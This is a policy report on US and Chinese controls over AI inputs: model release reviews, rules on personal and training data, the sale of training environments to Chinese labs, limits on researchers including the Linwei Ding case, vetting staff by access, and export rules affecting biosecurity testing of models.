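No second export-control order against a model has become public, although BIS sends such letters privately. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that it uses other kinds of pressure. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers first and to other paying customers later, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The release resembled that of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI presented the caution as its own, and there is no public evidence that officials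 chose the customers.

Critics of this arrangement mostly want published rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She proposes that the government keep its tests classified but publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has long done with encryption key lengths and chip performance figures. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category for newly controlled items once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

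Writing such a threshold would be much harder for a model than for a chip. Anyone can calculate a chip's total processing performance from its published specifications before the chip ships. A model's hacking ability can be measured only by testing it after training, and the result depends on the tools the testers provide, the safeguards they switch off and the number of attempts they allow. In July, government testers had models attack a simulated company network. A rule covering any model able to complete the attack would have included Kimi K3 along with the strongest closed models, but a rule requiring success in half the attempts would have excluded Kimi K3.

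## Whether training data can be guarded in the same way

BIS can set a performance threshold for chips, and officials could in principle choose a test of hacking ability for models. Neither method works for training data, because the danger depends on what the data contains and who wants it.

Governments worry that a rival may obtain personal data about citizens, such as where soldiers sleep or which politicians are in debt, and use it for spying or blackmail. They also worry that a rival may obtain the data that makes models capable, such as thousands of legal problems with expert solutions. Data of one kind is generally of little use for the other purpose. The United States has a detailed rule on personal data but almost no rules on the data that makes models capable.

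### The US rule on personal data

For years, foreign buyers could legally get Americans' personal data from brokers. President Biden ordered the Justice Department to stop this in February 2024, and the department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025. The Trump administration kept Biden's order in force, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

The rule covers six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based in those countries or at least half-owned by them, and foreigners who live there or work for those governments and companies. The text of the rule, the Justice Department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, counts what one seller gives one buyer over 12 months and sets a threshold for each type of data:

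| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a full survey of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Face scans, fingerprints and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

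Above these amounts, an American company may not sell the data to a covered buyer. It may still hire a covered contractor or employee, or accept a covered investor, if it meets government security requirements such as encryption. The ban also covers those deals when they involve genomic or similar data. These restrictions apply to any amount of data about government staff or about the location of devices at listed government sites.

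Removing names does not exempt a seller from the rule. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) explains that buyers can often identify people by combining datasets, and can draw conclusions about a whole population from a small sample.

Suppose a self-driving company in Arizona, owned by a firm in Shanghai, records the positions of its 1,500 cars, and the parent pays for a licence to train its driving software on the records. The rule bars this deal because a paid licence counts as a sale, the parent is a covered buyer and 1,500 devices exceed the threshold. The sale would be legal with 800 cars, unless the records included positions at listed government sites.

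Under the rule, a geneticist in Boston may share the genomes of 5,000 Americans with a colleague in Beijing for a joint paper if no money changes hands. The same transfer would be illegal if the Beijing university had paid the geneticist a grant that required the sharing. The Chinese government could get the genomes in either case.

Some commenters asked the department to exempt people who agree to the sale of their own data. It refused and compared the rule to export controls, which do not let a company decide whether to send sensitive technology to an adversary. Privacy law protects a person's choices about data, but the department sees the combined effect of those choices as the danger.

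Export controls and the data rule differ on who counts as foreign. The deemed-export rule treats a Chinese engineer in California as a foreign person. The data rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person unless the Justice Department names them individually, so the same engineer can work with a million Americans' health records.

### How far the rule reaches AI

One of the department's examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) concerns a Chinese company's American subsidiary that trains a chatbot on Americans' health records. The subsidiary may not sell its parent a subscription if it knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce those records when a user asks the right question. A model can therefore count as a container for its training data, an idea that also underlies the entries on "important data" in China's October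 draft.

But the rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, and data that is lawfully public. Those exclusions cover nearly everything a developer uses to train a language model, from web pages and computer code to expert-written problems. The department has said it may later look at data scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. For now, a Chinese laboratory can collect the whole American public web without breaking the rule.

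### China's rules on data leaving the country

China's rules cover more kinds of data and apply to every destination. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, ranks data by how much its loss or misuse could harm the country, with "core data" above "important data". The law also lets the government apply export controls to some data and retaliate against countries that discriminate against China in the data trade.

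Companies have had trouble finding out which data counts as "important". In *Moving Data, Moving Target*, Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024) trace the problem to a Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 and did not clearly define the term. Some companies kept data in China as a precaution. Rules issued in March 2024 required companies to identify and declare their important data, but exempted data from review if no authority had labelled it important. Sacks and colleagues think the inconsistency was deliberate, and it leaves officials plenty of room to decide later.

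The 2024 rules were clearer about personal data, and looser than before. A music app can generally copy the listening records of 50,000 Chinese users to Singapore freely. For 600,000 users it needs a standard contract or a certificate, and for 1.2 million it needs a security review by the internet regulator. The count restarts every January. Before 2024 the review was required from 100,000 people, and the count ran for up to two years.

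| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations covered | Six countries | All |
| Ordinary personal data | Sales banned above 100,000 people, for linked identifiers | Contract or certificate from 100,000 people, security review from 1 million |
| Sensitive personal data | Sales banned above 100 to 10,000 people, depending on type | Security review above 10,000 people, according to Mondaq's *Data Security in China* |
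| Data that is not about individuals | Not covered | Security review for any amount of "important data" |

Some free-trade zones have published their own lists of which data can leave the country without further steps. Beijing's zone, for example, set generous limits for retail and pharmaceutical companies.

The Chinese government also tries to increase the supply of data at home. *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data* (Feng and Cao, 2025) reports from a Shenyang office where a Canadian company, Sapien AI, employed about 60 people to label maps of Chinese streets for a self-driving program. Shenyang is one of seven cities that want to become centres for data labelling, and it offers cheap loans and offices. Sapien's founder said that data for models trained in China had to stay there. This claim goes further than the general transfer rules, but it explains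 why a foreign company would hire labellers in China.

According to the newsletter Forward Future, China's National Data Administration published a plan in June 2026 for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, and it wants to share some of the datasets with other countries. State-backed collections such as WanJuan already offer foreign developers Chinese-language text in line with "mainstream Chinese values". Beijing has an interest in sharing such text rather than guarding it, because foreign models trained on it may repeat the Chinese government's view of Taiwan or Tibet.

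### The trade in specialised training data

American data companies sell training material to Chinese laboratories, and no law prohibits these exports. The most valuable products are training environments, which developers use late in training for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or rubric scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

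ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a vendor that builds a working copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for judging slides. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code, including the bugs and the engineers' repairs, and test whether the model can find the same fixes.

Making these products takes a lot of expert time. For one set of tests, the American company Mercor had 256 professionals, including former bankers and corporate lawyers, spend five to ten days each building simulated firms. Together, that is five to ten years of work for one person. A good copy of an office chat program costs about $300,000, and a buyer who wants to keep an environment exclusive pays four or five times the normal price.

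Mercor reports training a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 on 1,928 specialist-written tasks. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16 to 27 per cent. Mercor sells this kind of data and ran the test itself, but the figures suggest that a small, well-made dataset can greatly improve a model in a narrow field.

There is good evidence that data companies sell to China, but not of how much they sell. A Forbes investigation in August 2026 found that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing worked with Chinese companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year on American data companies, roughly what it cost to train Grok 4.

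*Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes that figure to two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for training environments. Two companies' sales are better known. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese laboratories, about half its revenue, and Mercor earns about $40 million, or 2 per cent of its $2 billion annual revenue rate. Other vendors would have to account for more than $400 million to make up the total.

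ChinaTalk named nine American vendors with Chinese customers and saw data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. It did not establish that all nine sold environments. It also raised concerns about environments for hacking or biology, but found no proof that vendors had sold those to China.

ChinaTalk's best argument is that Chinese laboratories save computing power by buying training environments that American laboratories have already tested. Many environments are faulty, and a laboratory has to use computing power to find out which ones work. Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they skip much of this trial and error. The model's practice attempts can take more than 70 per cent of the time in this stage of training, and they need fast memory, which China is short of. Even when an American customer has paid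 for exclusivity, the vendor learns from its mistakes and avoids them for the next client.

### Dagher's proposal

Ibrahim Dagher (2026), a law and doctoral student at Yale, wants Washington to stop this trade. His *America Must Protect Its Training Data* cites the $500 million estimate and the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote that access to Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75 per cent of the market.

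Dagher would build on the Justice Department's existing data rule. Because that rule excludes data that does not relate to individuals, the president would have to sign a new order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. The order would declare the supply of AI development services to countries of concern an emergency. The department would then ban sales to a list of Chinese developers and require vendors to find out who owns any other customer and what it will use the data to train.

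Dagher's main reply to the objection that data is hard to control is that there are few sellers and few customers. Anthropic could not sort its many users by nationality in June, but a vendor with a handful of large clients can find out who they are. People who report IEEPA violations also receive bounties of 10 to 30 per cent under existing whistleblower laws, a strong incentive to report in companies that each use tens of thousands of contractors.

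The legal route has a weakness that Dagher only partly deals with. IEEPA does not let a president block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. The Justice Department reads this exception narrowly, so that it does not cover technical data or anything that does not yet exist when the parties make the deal. Dagher therefore aims the ban at custom work, which a vendor makes after the customer orders it. But Forbes found that some of the sales are standard datasets that vendors sell to several buyers, and these are the products that let Chinese laboratories copy American choices. A simulated office is probably technical enough to regulate anyway, but a lawyer's written reasoning about a case looks much more like the books that the exception protects.

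Other objections are practical. A rule on American sellers would not by itself bind a company such as Toloka, which is registered in Amsterdam and makes scientific and engineering datasets. China also has its own data companies, although Nathan Lambert, after visiting most of its leading laboratories, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Chinese developers could also rely more on distillation, which the US government is already struggling to stop.

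The Chinese state newspaper Global Times calls the trade normal business. Its article *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* argues that a ban would make foreign customers doubt American companies, and that each country is better at some kinds of data work. It also mentions that one vendor gets only about 2 per cent of its revenue from China. That weakens the article's case, since a ban would cost that vendor very little, though it would hurt AfterQuery far more.

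Washington could also use its own purchasing as leverage. Representative Michael McCaul has said that data companies must stop working for China if they want government contracts. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, wants closer scrutiny of such contractors and targeted limits on sales, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Surge, for example, has worked for the US Air Force and Army and reportedly supplies Tencent. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, a label Tencent disputes. Contract terms would avoid the problem with IEEPA, but they would not affect vendors that do no government work.

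### The theft at Mercor

A ban on sales would not have prevented the theft Mercor reportedly suffered in 2026. On 30 March the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of the company's data, including source code, profiles of its experts and video interviews with them. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising the buyer exclusive use. For comparison, Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

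No outsider has established how much training data the hackers took. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the theft had exposed how it develops its models. There is no public evidence that a Chinese laboratory bought the files. The breach raised both worries about data, because the stolen files allegedly held experts' personal details as well as company secrets.

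Data companies are harder to protect than the developers they supply. A developer can cap the traffic leaving the servers that hold its weights, because the weights rarely need to leave them. But a data company has to send large files to customers, and tens of thousands of contractors need some access to its systems. Kannegieter wants the government to give such companies the kind of help the NSA already gives defence contractors: threat intelligence, testing and support after an attack. NSPM-11 provides for similar help to the companies that build the most advanced models, and extending it to a few data vendors would cost little.

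### Which data a government can guard

Governments have little hope of keeping public text from a rival. They can restrict the sale of personal data, as the US rule does, but this mostly protects against spying. Only specialised training data fits the case for guarding all the inputs together, because skilled people write it, models help to make it, and it saves the buyer computing power. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on AI models than on its employees.

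Specialised data, like chips, also has few sellers, but it can be copied like a model. Its value falls quickly as models improve, and ChinaTalk expects developers eventually to get similar material from a model such as GPT-6 Astra instead of a vendor. A ban would therefore delay Chinese laboratories by months, not years, and would not recover data that vendors have already sold. A narrow rule would still be worthwhile, particularly since the US government already bars Chinese data suppliers from its own AI export packages while letting American ones sell to Chinese laboratories. But a rule on datasets would not stop specialists from taking their knowledge elsewhere. A doctor who has learned to write good diagnostic problems for Mercor can write them for a company in Singapore.

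## Whether limits on researchers keep knowledge in or drive it out

Much of the skill needed to build a frontier model moves mainly when people change jobs. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer: "The best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person."

Supporters of limits on foreign researchers argue that a country guarding its chips and models should also watch who works on them. Opponents reply that people carry knowledge in as well as out, and that the United States has gained far more than it has lost. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that American research depends on openness, so limits risk weakening the United States more than China. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) calls reviving the inflow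 of foreign talent the most important step for keeping the American lead. The two sides disagree mainly about how much knowledge flows each way, and whether a government can stop harmful departures without discouraging useful researchers from coming.

### The American measures

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but prosecutors who went after academics mostly accused them of failing to declare Chinese posts or funding on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists whom the government openly investigated and two dozen whom it charged. Most cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World. Prosecutors dropped others, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. By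 then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022, saying that people had come to see it as unfairly portraying residents of Chinese origin as disloyal. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

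The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. By July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists, and nine in ten cases concerned China. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to the journal column *Pandora's Box*.

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-linked institutions but exempts undergraduates. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Officials judge applicants by the institutions they come from, so the rule can exclude a medical imaging student from a listed university while admitting a weapons specialist from an unlisted one.

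Policy since 2025 has been less consistent. In May of that year the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students with links to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for a year. Officials then exempted most people already in the country who were changing from another visa. A laboratory could therefore hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford without paying the fee, but a university had to pay it to recruit a postdoctoral researcher from Zurich. The fee might lead a university department to give up a hire that a frontier developer would still make.

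An employer filing an H-1B petition must also certify either that the worker needs no deemed-export licence or that the company will get one before granting access (Upadhyay 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*). A wrong certification can lead to civil fines of more than $374,000 per violation, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese citizens from the department's 17 national laboratories, where the government does much of its AI and nuclear weapons research. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received clearance to work there in fiscal year 2024, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), which relies on The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

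The senators argued that vetting individuals cannot work, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people abroad. The second point is stronger, since a researcher with a spotless record and no wish to spy may still have parents in Shanghai whom officials can threaten. But a ban on Chinese citizens would not cover naturalised Americans with parents there, and it would also exclude researchers with no close family in China.

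### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips work together, and the system that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer.

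During those months Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google identity card so that Ding would seem to be at the office. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

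In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

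On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too light, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

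The theft was real, and there have been other cases. The Justice Department describes an engineer named Gong, who was sentenced to nearly four years for stealing trade secrets. He had applied for Chinese talent-programme money for signal-converting chips, stressing their use in radar and missiles.

But few of the American measures would have stopped Ding. He arrived ten years before Proclamation 10043. He became a permanent resident in 2021, before the thefts began, so under export law he was no longer a foreign person and Google needed no deemed-export licence for him. A ban on all Chinese citizens would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded every other Chinese researcher. Google could have caught him more easily by noticing that he had been uploading files to a personal account for a year. Zhisuan did develop a software platform for training models, but nobody has shown publicly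 that it built anything like Google's supercomputer. The documents may not have been enough without the colleagues who knew how to use them.

### What the scrutiny did to scientists

Several groups of economists and social scientists have tried to measure the effects of American scrutiny. Most use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how one group changed after an event with how a similar group changed over the same period. In a study of the NIH investigations, citations fell after 2018 for all the scientists in the sample, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. They fell by about 9 per cent more for scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China, and that extra fall is the estimated effect of the investigations.

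Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) carried out that study in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, then refined the estimate by adjusting for differences between the scientists. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers students as well as established researchers. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect on China.

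| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues, on students | Online CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates from 2008 to 2019, and 50,890 graduates of American universities | After 2016, ethnically Chinese students were 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating |
| Flynn and colleagues, on researchers | Publication records in science and engineering | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8 to 11 per cent less and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China showed no similar fall |
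| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with past co-authors in China, against 78,086 with co-authors in other foreign countries | 2.1 per cent fewer papers and about 10 per cent fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers' publications before and after the China Initiative | Lower average quality among those who had worked with Americans |
| Xie and colleagues | Affiliations on 2.3 million papers, and a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities | More scientists returning to China each year. In the survey, 61 per cent had thought of leaving the United States |

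The results point the same way, but none of the studies focuses specifically on AI. The decline that Jia and colleagues found is also mostly in citations. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016, so some of the lost citations may reflect who was reading the papers rather than how good they were.

Flynn and colleagues date the change to about 2016, two years before the China Initiative. It also affected people whom no rule targeted, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and probable Chinese Americans, and it was larger in Republican-leaning states. They conclude that perceived hostility had a larger effect than formal exclusion. A narrow, well-drafted rule may therefore still drive people away if politicians accompany it with talk of enemies. The same finding weakens the case against any particular measure. The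 student data end in 2019, so they contain no evidence about Proclamation 10043.

The study by Xie and colleagues has the weakest design, because it had no comparison group and returns to China were already rising. By 2018, returns by experienced scientists were three to four times their 2005 to 2010 level, and by 2021 they were five to six times that level in most fields. Xie and colleagues also warn that their survey probably exaggerates fear, since worried people were more likely to answer it. The survey also found that 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

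The absolute numbers are small. ICAS, a Washington institute that has received Chinese funding, cites a later study that counted 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States in 2021, up from 900 in 2010. Two-thirds of the 2021 group went to China, compared with about half in 2010. These figures cover every field of science.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that nearly half had seven years' experience or less. The paper interprets this as a sign that older professors had left. But its data show the group growing by about 10 per cent a year, and a group that grows at that rate without losing anyone will have 49 per cent of its members from the last seven years. The finding is therefore as consistent with rapid hiring as with departures.

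### Where Chinese AI researchers work

Better evidence on AI comes from tracking individual researchers. The think tank MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute, sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Using the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin, MacroPolo (2020) found that 53 per cent worked outside that country, though only about one in ten of those with an American first degree worked outside the United States.

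Exactly 100 of the 675 had a Chinese first degree and worked at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, checked on them six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. That is close to the long-term stay rate for Chinese students who earn American doctorates, so the years of tension had made little difference to this group.

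These numbers give a rough idea of what a ban would do. If the United States had refused all 100, it would have lost 87 researchers to stop ten from taking their experience to China. But the ten were unusually influential. One was Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3. A supporter of limits could say that one researcher like Yang outweighs many ordinary ones. But nobody could have predicted his influence when he was a student, and a refusal might only have sent him to Toronto or London. Flynn and colleagues found that many of the Chinese students who avoided American universities chose other English-speaking countries.

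Fewer researchers arriving is a bigger worry for the United States than researchers leaving. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that researchers with Chinese first degrees rose from 29 per cent of its conference sample in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022. Over the same period the share of sampled researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China by 2025, more than double the 2019 share. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2019 share at 37 per cent, which would make the 2025 share slightly less than double.

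American policy explains only part of this change. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Chinese researchers had few places to do frontier work at home five or ten years ago and now have many. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China for study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Tighter American visa rules would have denied DeepSeek some experience, but they would not have applied to most of its researchers.

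The United States depends more on foreign researchers than China does. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a CSET finding cited by Just Security. That category is broad enough to include an American with a master's degree from Oxford, but even if the share of foreigners were only half as large, a general ban on foreign staff would be very damaging to American laboratories.

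### What China's exit controls can do

Unlike Washington, Beijing wants to stop its own experts from leaving. Approval rules like those reported in 2026 can keep an engineer from taking a job in California or describing unpublished work to a foreign investor. They do not restrict what the engineer's company publishes, and they cannot bring back anyone who has already emigrated.

The limits will probably do the most harm by changing the decisions of people who are not yet on the list. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times suggested that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying home and going abroad. Because officials reportedly choose people for their importance, an ambitious graduate has a reason to leave before becoming important. A Chinese researcher in Seattle who is considering founding a company in Beijing now has to wonder whether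 they could later return to Seattle. Yang and the other returnees came back to China before this doubt existed, and losing a few people like them could outweigh the benefit of preventing a larger number of ordinary departures.

Exit controls also don't address the reasons researchers want to leave. In ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), Yaqiu Wang lists censorship that blocks research materials, corruption in grant awards, and compulsory classes on "Xi Jinping Thought". Wang accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat but thinks it does not excuse wrongful prosecutions in the United States.

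There is little direct evidence so far. HRD's *China's AI talent hunt puts Singapore grads in global demand* reports that Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Trip.com stepped up recruitment at Singapore's two leading universities in 2026, and that pay for the best doctoral candidates rose sharply. This could be because the controls make recruitment harder, but a general shortage of AI researchers would have the same effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set up laboratories in Singapore in the year to June 2026 (Ang, 2026). Researchers in Singapore offices can work for either country's companies while living under neither government's rules, although the founders of Manus found that this protection was limited once they returned to China.

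Reports of departures from the United States are mostly anecdotes. The newsletter International Intrigue's *IS China winning the AI talent race?* describes a "steady but quiet stream" of AI experts leaving for China, without counting them. The Association of American Universities' *Resources on American Researchers Leaving the United States* (2026) lists press reports of scientists who left or decided not to come, including a battery specialist moving to Singapore. The association represents universities that depend on foreign students and federal grants. Conference papers and CVs will take a year or two to show whether either government's recent measures changed where people work.

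ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites Li, a researcher at Singapore's RSIS, a school of international studies, who expects mobility to depend on seniority. In Li's view, elite researchers and founders may keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less, so "the tacit layer", meaning skills that people learn by working together, stops moving. That seems right for American visas, which are hardest on people without a famous employer. China's controls would have the reverse effect, since they fall on the elite.

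### Vetting people by what they can reach

Companies that handle export-controlled technology have long been able to use a technology control plan instead of excluding foreigners. The plan sets out in writing who may see which controlled information and how the company will enforce this. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An aircraft maker can use such a plan to let a foreign engineer design cabin fittings without seeing the controlled parts of the engine.

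Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, of the Law Reform Institute, proposed in Just Security in July 2026 that AI developers adopt the same method. They wrote a month after Commerce had cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. They cite a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether, and dropped the idea after companies objected. Under their proposal, the harm a person could do determines how closely the company looks at that person:

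| What the employee can reach | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of hacking and weapons-related abilities | A review of "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries, ties to their agents, or business and financial links |
| Raw model weights, or the ability to disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and criteria adapted from government security clearances, such as foreign influence and money trouble |

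Khawam and Schnabel also want AI developers to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. AI developers need this safeguard, unlike other industries, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. Logging who opens controlled files, as an aircraft maker can, would miss it.

Under the plan, a company would still have to apply for a separate licence for each Chinese national before showing them controlled technology. A general exception covers citizens of many allied countries but not Chinese nationals. For information on the separate list of military technology, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Developers would probably have to keep those employees out of some weapons-related tests, but could let them do almost everything else.

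Ding's case shows two gaps in the proposal. He had access to documents about chips and data centres, not to model weights, so a developer that applied the proposal literally might have put him in the group with the lightest checks. His dealings with Chinese start-ups began three years after Google hired him, so checks at recruitment would have missed them. To close these gaps, a developer would need to apply the strictest checks to staff with access to infrastructure secrets and monitor file transfers by all staff, including American citizens.

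State law makes thorough checks on employees difficult. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that companies cannot sensibly share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. The government offered help with vetting in NSPM-11, and Khawam and Schnabel suggest that it keep the sensitive information and send companies only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

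Refusing an employee access without explanation would protect intelligence sources, but the employee could not challenge a mistake. The China Initiative showed how often officials could misread ordinary academic ties, and researchers with relatives in China would be the most likely to be refused. Allowing appeals to an official outside the investigating agency, with access to the evidence, would reduce the danger without making the evidence public. Even with that fault, vetting foreign staff according to their access seems a much better policy than banning them. It imposes the heaviest checks on a few dozen or a few hundred people at each company and lets the rest of the foreign staff work.

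### Safety tests that need foreign experts

Deemed-export rules can also hinder AI safety testing. Before releasing a frontier model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask it technical questions, set it multi-step laboratory tasks and try to get round its safeguards. Many of the best specialists come from Canada, the UK and elsewhere in Europe. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that a model's answers, and the testers' notes on them, can count as controlled technology, so sharing them with a foreign colleague can be a deemed export.

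An export licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks. A developer can wait, restrict the tests to Americans and lose expertise, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a submission to the White House, and asked for a general authorisation to make testing easier. OpenAI has an interest in faster releases, but it did not ask to do less testing.

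The problem is smaller for some kinds of information. Published research is exempt, and Commerce requires no licence to share many kinds of controlled biological technology with citizens of the Australia Group's 43 members, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. A Canadian can therefore often take part without a licence, while a specialist from Brazil or Singapore may need one. The State Department's rules on agents designed for military use are much stricter, and the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover these agents. Testing whether a model could help with such an agent may require separate permission for each foreign tester.

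Bloomfield and colleagues add that the rules can encourage testing. If a public model gave controlled biological information to foreign users, its developer could be responsible for an illegal export, so the developer has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. They want the two departments to keep that pressure on developers but make testing easier, by deciding on licences quickly and creating a narrow exception for approved organisations. These organisations would have to screen their staff, keep records for the government, accept audits and use foreign testers only from low-risk countries.

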